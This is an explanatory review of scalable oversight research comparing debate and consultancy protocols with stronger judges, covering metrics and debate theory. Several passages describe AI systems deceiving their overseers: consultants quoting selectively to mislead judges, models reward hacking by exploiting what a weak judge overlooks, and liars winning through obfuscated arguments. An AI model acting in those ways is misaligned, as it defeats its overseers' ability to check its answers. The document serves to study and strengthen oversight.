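# Better protocols or stronger judges: what has raised accuracy in scalable oversight experiments

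## How a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger AI system

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker judge can reliably evaluate the output of a stronger AI system. The judge is the person or model that reads the output and gives a verdict. The system may be stronger because it reasons better, knows more, or has access to a document the judge has never seen. In each case, the judge cannot check the system's plausible answer alone.

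Everyday uses of language models already raise the problem. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. The full output of an autonomous AI agent is even harder to judge, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats it as very difficult even for an expert to judge directly.

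*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn them by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's own ability, but the person can still recognise a good performance. Scalable oversight deals with a third kind of task, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find even when the answer is explained.

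Wrong verdicts do more damage when developers use them to train a model. Developers improve language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a smaller model than the one in training. It reads a solution to a mathematics problem and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the model that wrote it earns a reward of 0.75. Because the reward is calculated without the true answer, the model can also raise its reward by learning which mistakes the judge overlooks. Researchers call this reward hacking.

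Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge does more harm by endorsing a wrong answer, which teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, than by rejecting a right one, which only withholds a reward.

### One question under four arrangements

A protocol is the set of rules for who argues, what they may show, in what order, and what the judge sees. One reading-comprehension question shows how much these rules matter. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took its questions from QuALITY, a dataset about long texts, and used science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both possible answers describe her as the friend and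 neighbour of a character called Eddie. In answer A, which is correct, she joins Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but have lunch together. In answer B, Eddie uses the hike to teach her about isotopes.

A judge with no help from a stronger model sees only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge. Each answer mentions a friend, a neighbour and a hike, so the judge has little to go on beyond a guess about what sort of story this is. The naive judge serves as the baseline and as a check on whether a model acting as judge was trained on the story.

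In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent. The consultant can read the whole story. The judge sees the question, both answers, the consultant's arguments, its replies to questions, and any passages it quotes. A tool compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches as verified.

Suppose the consultant has to defend answer B. The story contains a scene in which Eddie explains isotopes, and the consultant can quote from it without showing the judge that Eddie was speaking at dinner, well after the hike. A sharp judge might ask where the conversation took place, but the consultant still chooses which passage to quote in reply. Khan and colleagues published a transcript of a similar case involving another story. The question was why nobody in town knows a man called Haron Gorka, and the consultant had to argue that he was using a false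 name. The judge asked outright whether Gorka might be a visitor from another star. The consultant answered by citing more townspeople who had never heard of him, and left out a line about centuries of travel between star systems.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. If evaluators cannot tell true answers from false ones, such training rewards answers that merely sound true. To reproduce that danger, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This also has the advantage of starting the judge at even odds, as in a debate between a right and a wrong answer.

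Consultancy is a flawed baseline because it may look worse than the practice it represents, since a real assistant is not usually told to defend an answer it would reject. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. A model with access to the whole story would probably choose the hike and the lunch, and the judge would then read a one-sided case for the correct answer. When the model chooses wrongly, the judge reads a case for the wrong answer in the same format, with nobody to object.

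Debate adds an objector by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, both debaters had the story, but the judge never saw it. In the first round of the Teena debate, debater A quoted lines about a morning of searching and a suggestion to eat sandwiches, while debater B quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes. In the second round, debater A replied that this explanation belonged to a dinner conversation, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B answered that the hike was an educational journey as well as a search, and by the third round was arguing that Teena's learning extended beyond any single conversation. The judge noticed that the isotopes came up at dinner and chose answer A with 85% confidence.

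The deciding fact was in the story all along, and this protocol gave one of the speakers a reason to bring it out. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion's move but can see who wins once two champions have played to the end. Khan and colleagues chose the Teena transcript as an example of a debate that went well. They also printed one in which the debater with the correct answer kept repeating a badly chosen quotation and the judge narrowly sided with the other debater.

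Finally, a judge with the full text receives the story, the question and the two answers. This judge can read the dinner scene directly and needs no debaters. The setup is not useful as oversight, since it assumes there is no gap between judge and system, but it gives an idea of the highest accuracy a judge using a protocol could reach.

### Hidden-text and visible-problem tasks

The Teena question is a hidden-text task, in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot see. This design gives researchers questions whose answers they know, so they can score the judge, and a judge who cannot reach those answers alone. In Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the person who has read the story stands for the expert and the "blind" judge for the non-expert, and the test is whether a protocol brings the judge closer to the expert's level. Fiction works well for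 this because general knowledge doesn't help with an invented plot.

The researchers also have to limit how much of the source text the judge sees. Without a limit, the debaters could eventually quote all of it, and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

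*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticizes debates that hide the reference text from the judge, on the grounds that the experimenters create this barrier artificially. A judge who does better after such a debate may simply have received some missing facts, which would have been just as useful from any other source. The improvement doesn't show that the same judge could evaluate an argument whose premises are all visible but whose logic is too difficult to follow.

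In a visible-problem task, the judge sees everything the debaters see and differs from them only in ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended debate experiments to such tasks in mathematics, coding and logic because they expected future systems to surpass people in skill as well as in information. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, gave the judge a programming problem and a proposed program and asked whether the program was correct. A second model can help by naming an input on which the program fails, which the judge can then trace through the code.

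On a hidden-text task, the unaided judge is close to guessing, so almost any honest information improves its accuracy. The judge may already be right fairly often on a visible-problem task, and a protocol then has to add something the judge would have missed. Poor arguments can also lead the judge to abandon a correct answer.

### Changing the protocol or changing the judge

When verdicts are wrong too often, researchers can either change the protocol or find a stronger judge. They have varied the following features of the protocol.

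| Protocol feature | What researchers change |
|---|---|
| Opponent | Whether anyone answers the first system. The second system may have to oppose it, or may be free to agree or disagree. |
| Verified quotations | Whether a tool confirms that quoted passages appear word for word in the source text. |
| Number of rounds | Whether the debaters make one statement each or go on to rebut one another. |
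| Speaking order | Whether the debaters write at the same time or in turn, which lets the second speaker answer the first within the round. |
| Judge's questions | Whether the judge only reads the exchange or can also interrupt with questions. |
| Argument format | How long an argument or critique may be, and what it has to contain. |

Several of these features change how much text the judge reads as well as the rules, so a careful experiment has to control for length. Khan and colleagues gave each of the two debaters 150 words per round and the consultant 300, so the judge read at most 900 words over three rounds under either protocol.

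The simplest way to improve the judge is to use a more capable model. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested four models of different strength as judges of the same strong debater. Researchers can also train the judge for the job. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training prepares a model to answer questions directly but gives it little practice in weighing a debate.

Researchers can also use several judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used panels of three to seven judges, some of which deliberated while others voted independently. Panels reach a verdict differently from a single judge, but they count as an improvement to the judge because their members read the same exchange. When the judges are human, researchers can also select more able or more expert people. Khan and colleagues trained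 and tested 30 recruits and kept 21. UK AISI's agenda adds less drastic measures: giving judges more time to reflect, giving confident judgements more weight, and providing help from weaker AI assistants.

### Models as stand-ins for human judges

Much of the research concerns human oversight, but many experiments use a language model as the judge, mainly because of cost. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study made about five million model calls across nine tasks, a scale no human panel could match. The human part of Khan and colleagues' study alone took more than a thousand hours of paid judging. Using models also makes comparisons cleaner, because an experimenter can replace a weak judge with a stronger one and change nothing else.

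In some settings, a weaker model may be the actual judge as well as a stand-in for a human in experiments. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they proposed training models to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2026 that developers might naturally use a model of the previous generation to judge the next one during training. In such cases, an experiment with a weaker model as judge resembles real use quite closely.

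Experiments with model judges need more caution as evidence about people. Model judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, and Khan and colleagues had to swap the order of the debaters and enforce word limits to control these biases. Carro and colleagues tested human and model judges on debates about the same topics, and their results give good reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

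### Why the choice matters for research

Researchers studying debate have mostly tried to find the best protocol. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five studies from 2023 and 2024 that assess protocols, mainly debate, by their effect on the judge's accuracy. Work on protocols and work on judges compete for the same researchers and budgets. A laboratory can pay for extra debaters and longer exchanges, or for expert readers and training a model to judge.

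Each new generation of models brings more capable judges, whether or not anyone works on oversight. If stronger judges gain less from debate, protocol research loses value as models improve, and the money would do more good elsewhere. If they gain more, a laboratory that neglects either protocols or judges gets less out of the other. In either case, better judges cannot be the whole solution, because the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to judge it.

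The UK institute's alignment team treats both the protocol and the judge as necessary. Its post *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement from debate. Developers may still have to make most of these decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

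## How to compare a protocol gain with a judge gain

To choose between a better protocol and a stronger judge, a laboratory needs to know what each adds alone and what they add together. That takes four measurements on the same questions, one for each pairing of a weak or strong judge with a plain or improved protocol. The plain protocol might be consultancy and the improved one debate. The figures below are invented.

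| | Plain protocol | Improved protocol | Protocol gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Strong judge | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Judge gain | 30 points | 22 points | |

The protocol gain is the rise in accuracy when the protocol improves and the judge stays the same. The judge gain is the rise when a stronger judge takes over and the protocol stays the same. The interaction is the difference between the two protocol gains:

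Interaction = (strong judge's protocol gain) − (weak judge's protocol gain) = 12 − 20 = −8 points

Subtracting the judge gains gives the same figure, 22 − 30 = −8. The two improvements are complements if the interaction is positive, meaning each adds more accuracy when the other is present, and substitutes if it is negative.

An experiment with only one judge can measure a protocol gain but not how that gain depends on the judge's strength. Elasky and colleagues gave the same debate and consultancy transcripts to a weaker and a stronger judge, and found that debate's advantage over consultancy shrank with the stronger one.

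The interaction is also harder to measure than either gain, because it includes the sampling error of all four cells. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task. With 128 independent questions in each cell of the table, the 95% confidence interval around −8 would run from about −22 to +6, which is too wide to show whether the two improvements are substitutes or complements. Using the same questions in every cell narrows the interval, but a single small task will rarely be enough to distinguish the two.

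### The same figures on three scales

Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a judge who starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points. In the example, the strong judge would have had to reach 100% to match the weak judge's gain. Measuring gains in percentage points therefore tends to make better protocols and stronger judges look like substitutes whenever the strong judge is already good.

An alternative is to measure the share of the judge's errors that the protocol removes. The weak judge made 50 errors in 100 verdicts, and the improved protocol removed 20 of them, or 40%. The strong judge made 20 errors, and the protocol removed 12, or 60%. By this measure, the protocol helped the strong judge more.

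Another way to compare the gains is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. The weak judge goes from ln(50/50) = 0 to ln(70/30) = 0.85, and the strong judge goes from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(92/8) = 2.44, a gain of 1.06. This scale suits the idea that a good argument adds a fixed weight of evidence. The weight that lifts a judge from 50% to 70% would lift a judge at 80% to about 90%, slightly below the 92% that the strong judge reached.

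| Scale | Weak judge's gain | Strong judge's gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 12 | Substitutes |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 60% | Complements |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.06 | Complements |

The words "complement" and "substitute" therefore mean little until someone names the scale. The right scale depends on the purpose. A lab that wants as many correct verdicts as possible from a fixed number of questions should count percentage points. Per thousand questions, the protocol adds 200 correct verdicts with the weak judge and 120 with the strong one. If the lab mainly worries about the remaining wrong verdicts, perhaps because it will train on them, the share of errors removed is more informative.

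Some results are the same on all three scales. If the protocol removes a smaller share of the strong judge's errors than of the weak judge's, the strong judge also gains less in points and in log-odds. If the strong judge gains more points despite starting higher, and both judges start at 50% or better, it also gains more on the other two scales. Only results between these cases, like the invented one, depend on the scale.

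### Performance gap recovered

Debate experiments often use a fourth measure, the performance gap recovered, which comes from research on training strong models with labels from weak ones. Burns and colleagues defined it in 2023, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates their procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, one large model on the small model's labels, and another large model on correct labels to serve as the ceiling. The measure is the share of the performance gap between the small model and the ceiling that the first large model closes.

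Khan and colleagues adapted the formula to protocols:

Performance gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − accuracy of the unaided judge) / (accuracy of the fully informed judge − accuracy of the unaided judge)

A value of 0 means that the protocol did not improve the judge's accuracy, and a value of 1 means that the judge did as well as one who had read the source text. Khan and colleagues reported about 0.6 for debate. The formula does not give a meaningful result when the floor is above the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in that case. The measure is also unreliable when the two are close together. If the unaided judge scores 88% and the fully informed judge 92%, a chance difference of two points in the judge's score under the protocol changes the result by 0.5.

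The measure corrects for some questions remaining hard even with the full text. Suppose the plain protocol in the example is the judge working unaided, and that with the text the weak judge would reach 90% and the strong judge 95%. Debate then recovers 20 of 40 points (50%) for the weak judge and 12 of 15 points (80%) for the strong judge.

However, performance gap recovered cannot show how much a better judge improves accuracy. Each judge has its own floor and ceiling, and a stronger judge usually raises both. A laboratory could replace its judge, get many more correct verdicts, and see no change in the gap recovered.

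Visible-problem tasks are also difficult because they have no hidden text, so researchers can't set a ceiling by showing it to the judge. Kenton and colleagues could test a fully informed judge only on their hidden-text tasks. For visible-problem tasks, researchers have to pick another ceiling, such as the debater's own accuracy, and the result depends on which one they pick.

### Macro-F1 and judges who approve too much

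Accuracy is a fair score when the judge chooses between two answers and the correct one is equally likely to come first or second. A judge who always picks the first answer then scores 50%. But in many oversight tasks, the judge sees one proposed answer and decides whether it is correct. Strong models are usually right on many of these tasks, so a judge can score well by approving everything.

If 70 of 100 proposed answers are correct, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. A second judge that approves 49 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 21 of the 30 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 70%. The second judge is more useful, because the first one's verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong.

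Macro-F1 separates the two judges. For each class, correct and incorrect, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the class "incorrect", a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer that the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that the judge approves. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 for the class "correct" and 0 for the class "incorrect", for an average of 0.41. The discriminating judge gets 0.77 and 0.58, for an average of 0.67.

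Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of correct answers differed between their tasks and because protocols change how readily a judge approves an answer. Consultancy in particular makes judges more likely to agree. A protocol that only made judges more agreeable would raise accuracy wherever most answers were correct, and the experimenters could mistake this for better judgement. Macro-F1 also works for judges with the opposite bias, such as their judge Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to reject correct answers shown without any argument.

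Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, but wrongly approved answers do more harm in training, so it helps to check their rate as well. Macro-F1 still depends somewhat on the share of answers that are correct. The discriminating judge above would score 0.70 if half the answers were correct. A gain of 0.10 in macro-F1 is therefore not equivalent to a gain of 10 points in accuracy.

### How the baseline sets the size of the gain

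A protocol gain is the difference in accuracy between a protocol and its baseline, so a low baseline makes the gain larger. Assigned consultancy gives a particularly low baseline. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the experimenters assign the wrong answer in half the cases, the judge is right in 80% of the cases where the consultant's answer is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, which averages 50%.

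In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues' consultant would have chosen correctly on 84% of the text-only questions without a hidden source. With that consultant, the same gullible judge scores about 70%. If the judge scores 75% with debate, the gain is 25 points over assigned consultancy but 5 points over open consultancy, even though the judge and the debate are the same in both comparisons.

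Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. To obtain open consultancy without running new exchanges, they kept only the consultations in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger makes a case for the arrangement as an oversight method in its own right, arguing that it can work even with an AI system that may be deceiving its developers, provided that they train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

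Open consultancy has its own weakness as a baseline, because a judge who always believes the consultant is right exactly as often as the consultant chooses the correct answer. A high score may therefore reflect only the consultant's ability and honesty.

The unaided judge is a stricter baseline on visible-problem tasks than on hidden-text tasks, where its accuracy is close to chance. Kenton and colleagues said that a clear lead over the unaided judge would be strong evidence for debate, but they did not consistently find one on their visible-problem tasks.

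A judge's "unaided" accuracy can mean its accuracy at solving a programming problem or at checking someone else's program. Because these are different tasks, Elasky and colleagues included a baseline in which the judge reads the proposed answer without any argument for or against it. They consider this the closest match to how models are ordinarily used to score answers during training.

Carro and colleagues used each judge as its own baseline by asking for a verdict before and after the debate. They tested some model judges with and without instructions that gave half of them a true general belief about the topic and half a false one. Without the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.8% before the debates and 91.3% after them. With the instructions, its score rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The same model reading the same set of debates therefore gained either nothing or about ten points, depending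 on whether the experimenters had lowered its starting accuracy.

The selection of questions has a similar effect. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* keeps only questions on which two stronger models disagree and one of them is right. This removes the easy questions that both models get right and fixes their average accuracy at 50%. A weak judge that trusts one of the two at random will therefore be right about half the time, whereas on an unselected set, trusting a stronger model might be its best strategy. Accuracy figures from selected and unselected question sets are therefore not comparable.

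### The case against judge accuracy

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue that better baselines do not solve the problem, because judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models are fairly truthful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols on accuracy, although it provides no oversight, since the judge would believe the system even if it began to lie.

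The measure they propose asks how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Researchers run the protocol twice on each question, once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system defended. The agent score difference is

Agent score difference = log(probability when defending the true answer) − log(probability when defending the false answer)

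If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying system with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge fully believes the system in both runs, so lying earns the same reward as telling the truth.

In a debate between identical debaters who write at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript, so the agent score difference reduces to a measure of the judge's accuracy, which is not the case in consultancy. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that accuracy was the wrong measure for comparing the two protocols in earlier experiments. The agent score difference needs no assumption about how often a consultant would choose to lie. It also makes the unaided judge a usable baseline on hidden-text tasks, because an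 AI system facing that judge scores highest by defending whatever the judge already believes.

They tried the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, each paired with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The stronger models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers replaced the logarithmic score with a squared-error version, which avoids infinite values and runs from −2 to 2.

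| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate came out ahead, by about 1.0 or more over consultancy but by less than 0.2 over the unaided judge, so the choice of baseline matters as much here as it does with accuracy. Consultancy did far worse than a one-sided argument without questions, and Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation gives the consultant a chance to manipulate the judge. They call the experiment a demonstration. It used a single judge model, so it cannot measure a judge gain or show whether debate's lead would grow or shrink with a better judge.

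### Reasons to keep accuracy

The agent score difference measures the system's incentive to be truthful, but a laboratory that needs to know which of a thousand answers are correct cares about the number of correct verdicts. A judge can create a strong incentive and still give many wrong verdicts. For example, a judge might give true answers a probability of 0.4 and false answers 0.1 when the system defends them. The difference is log 4, or 1.39, which is a strong incentive, but this judge would reject every true answer.

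Measuring accuracy also requires less role-play from the models. To compute the agent score difference, researchers have to instruct a model to defend a false answer and assume that it argues as a deceptive system would. Sudhir and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their own benchmark and of earlier debate experiments. Under an open protocol, the model chooses which answer to defend, so accuracy reflects how that model behaves by choice, even if it reveals little about a future model that lies.

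Kenton and colleagues reported accuracy separately for questions on which the stronger model had chosen the right answer and questions on which it had chosen the wrong one. This breakdown answers much of the OpenTrust objection, because OpenTrust would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, which would show that it isn't oversight. Most of the experiments also report accuracy, so it is the practical measure for comparing them, as long as the baseline and this breakdown are reported too.

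### Steps of different sizes and different costs

In the invented example, the judge gain was larger than the protocol gain, but this holds only for those two judges and those two protocols. Judge changes and protocol changes have no common unit of size. Moving to the next model in a product line may be a large step or a small one, and it has no natural equivalent in a protocol change such as adding an opponent or a quotation checker.

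Researchers also have no settled way to rank judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* represents capability as a single number and assumes that accuracy rises with it, which simplifies proofs but does not show where any real model falls on the scale. Carro and colleagues ranked models by public leaderboards and called this a limited measure. Elasky and colleagues used the share of problems each model could solve alone, although a model that solves problems well may not judge well. Among Kenton and colleagues' four judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 performed about equally well, so replacing one with the other would have changed judge strength very little.

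Cost gives a rough common unit for comparing the two improvements, but they use different resources. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, the two debaters each drafted 16 versions of every argument and submitted the most persuasive. A three-round debate therefore took 96 drafts from the stronger model for one question, while an unaided judge needs none. Developers must generate these drafts again for every question. They can train a judge once and use it many times, but a larger model costs more to run for each verdict.

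With human judges, the scarce resource is usually the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes to measure the effort of oversight by the smallest number of bits of a debate transcript that a judge has to inspect to decide a question correctly. Its main result is that this number can be small even for complex problems. By that measure, a debate could be long and use a lot of computation but still require little effort from the judge.

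## What theory says about the protocol and the judge

A judge can settle a long debate with little effort because the debaters only have to lay out the part of the argument they disagree about. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 case for debate on this idea. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", although they add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

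### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

One of their examples is counting the primes below one million. The correct answer is 78,498, but the first debater claims 78,499. The judge can test a single number for primality but has no time to test a million. The debate then goes as follows.

1. The first debater gives a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong.
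2. The second debater names a half with a wrong count.
3. The first debater splits that half in two and gives new counts, and the second debater again names a wrong one.
4. After about 20 splits, the range contains a single number, which the first debater has wrongly counted as prime or wrongly left out. The judge tests it, and the first debater loses.

The judge has done about 20 additions and one primality test. If the first debater had given the correct total and counts throughout, the second debater would have had no wrong count to name, so telling the truth is the winning strategy.

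Ordinary arguments can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between a coder and a reviewer about a large change to a program. The reviewer says one function returns a wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, which relies on a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number.

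A debate ends when neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and the judge should not stop it on first feeling sure. In another example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

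Irving and colleagues support the argument with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with a realistic amount of computing time who checks one explanation can settle problems in a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly before the same judge, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

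### What the argument assumes about the judge

The judge has to be able to settle the last step of a debate, but doesn't always need to understand the subject to do so. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether one line follows from three others that both debaters accept. A judge who doesn't know the technical terms can still see that the line follows. Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but is not.

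The argument also assumes that no shared bias misleads the judges. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. The honest debater may need a premise that both debaters accept but the judge rejects, and the judge then reaches the wrong verdict even though the honest debater made no mistake.

Random errors are easier to deal with than shared ones. If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding judges lowers accuracy further.

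Finally, the judge has to rule against a debater who makes two points and has one refuted, because otherwise the debate could not follow a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this rule unnatural and will keep believing the other point if it was emotionally convincing.

They infer from the complexity result that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can achieve. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

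### What it assumes about the debaters

The argument also holds only if the debaters play close to optimally and are evenly matched, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Using two copies of one model makes the debaters evenly matched, but training could still cycle. Both copies could learn to be honest and lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, after which one of them could start lying again and win.

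The 2018 paper included one small experiment with nearly optimal play. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Both chose their pixels with a search program that had full access to the judge.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
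| Debate, liar free to change digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Compared with showing the judge random pixels, the full protocol raised accuracy by 37.0 points with four pixels and 29.5 with six, but it removed just over 70% of the errors in both cases. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit in advance, which added 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. The debaters could not lie about a pixel or hide a flaw in a long chain of reasoning, so the experiment did not test the problem that later arose in debates in words.

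### Errors that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting example, the second debater always knows which half has the wrong count. Human experiments at OpenAI, which Irving described in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, showed what happens without that knowledge. Beth Barnes, a researcher Irving had hired, asked people to debate the answers to physics problems before a judge who did not know the solution. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, one after another, until she found one she could not fix.

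In 2020, Barnes reported the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater could win with an argument that sounded right but had so many parts that neither debater could find the error in it. If the honest debater said there must be a flaw, the dishonest one could ask where it was.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also illustrate it with prime numbers. Their example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The liar claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one range does, but not which, and has to guess. The liar then divides the chosen range into ten, and the process repeats until a single candidate is left. To expose the lie, the honest debater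 would have to guess right about 300 times in a row. Otherwise the debate ends at a candidate that does not divide the number, and the judge correctly confirms the liar's last statement.

A somewhat stronger judge would hardly change this. If the judge could check a million candidates at the end instead of one, the debate would be six rounds shorter out of about 300, and the honest debater would still have almost no chance of ending up in the right range. The judge already decided the last step correctly, so more skill at that step cannot help. A judge who could find the factors would not be fooled by the argument, but would be stronger than both debaters.

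A judge that distrusted every long argument nobody can fully check would reject true claims along with false ones. A debater defending a number that really is prime could present the same argument, with the same ten ranges, and it would be sound.

Irving thinks any scalable oversight method could run into this problem once AI systems are beyond what people can reliably supervise, though he does not regard this as certain. His examples include constitutional AI, in which a model critiques answers against written principles. The problem appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone trying to produce it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may often drift towards it.

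### Two protocols designed in response

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a related weakness in the original theory, which is that the honest debater may need an impossibly large amount of computation. Its protocols let an honest debater with a realistic amount always win, even against a liar with vastly more. The judge still rules on only a small part of the argument.

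The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The honest debater can then go through the steps and find the false one. The liar in the factoring example could not write such an argument, because it would have to list more candidates than anyone could write down. However, the protocol loses much of what made debate attractive, which was that the debaters had to produce only the disputed part of the argument.

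The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the narrowing but changes the opponent's job. The prover makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction right, and the reward is larger the further off the estimate was. The protocol compares each round's estimates with those from the round before, and the last round's estimates with a human judgement.

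Suppose a lying prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can consistently say that the overall claim is false while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. If the prover hides the error again in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The liar therefore loses under these rules, even though an error that nobody could find would have let it win under the old ones.

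Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover, provided that each claim splits into a small number of subclaims. Their guarantee for honest provers also requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not have a large effect on the conclusion. Their example of a stable argument is a review of drug trials in which two thirds of the studies find that the drug works. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, the majority would not change. An argument that fails if any one of many delicate steps fails is much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct. The prover can avoid this by finding a more robust argument for the same conclusion, if there is one.

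An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the six authors found and fixed the error. The reward that the corrected theorem guarantees to an honest prover shrinks with every level of the debate. With the stability of the drug example and four levels below the first claim, it is about a thousandth of the largest reward available in the last round, so the training signal would be weak.

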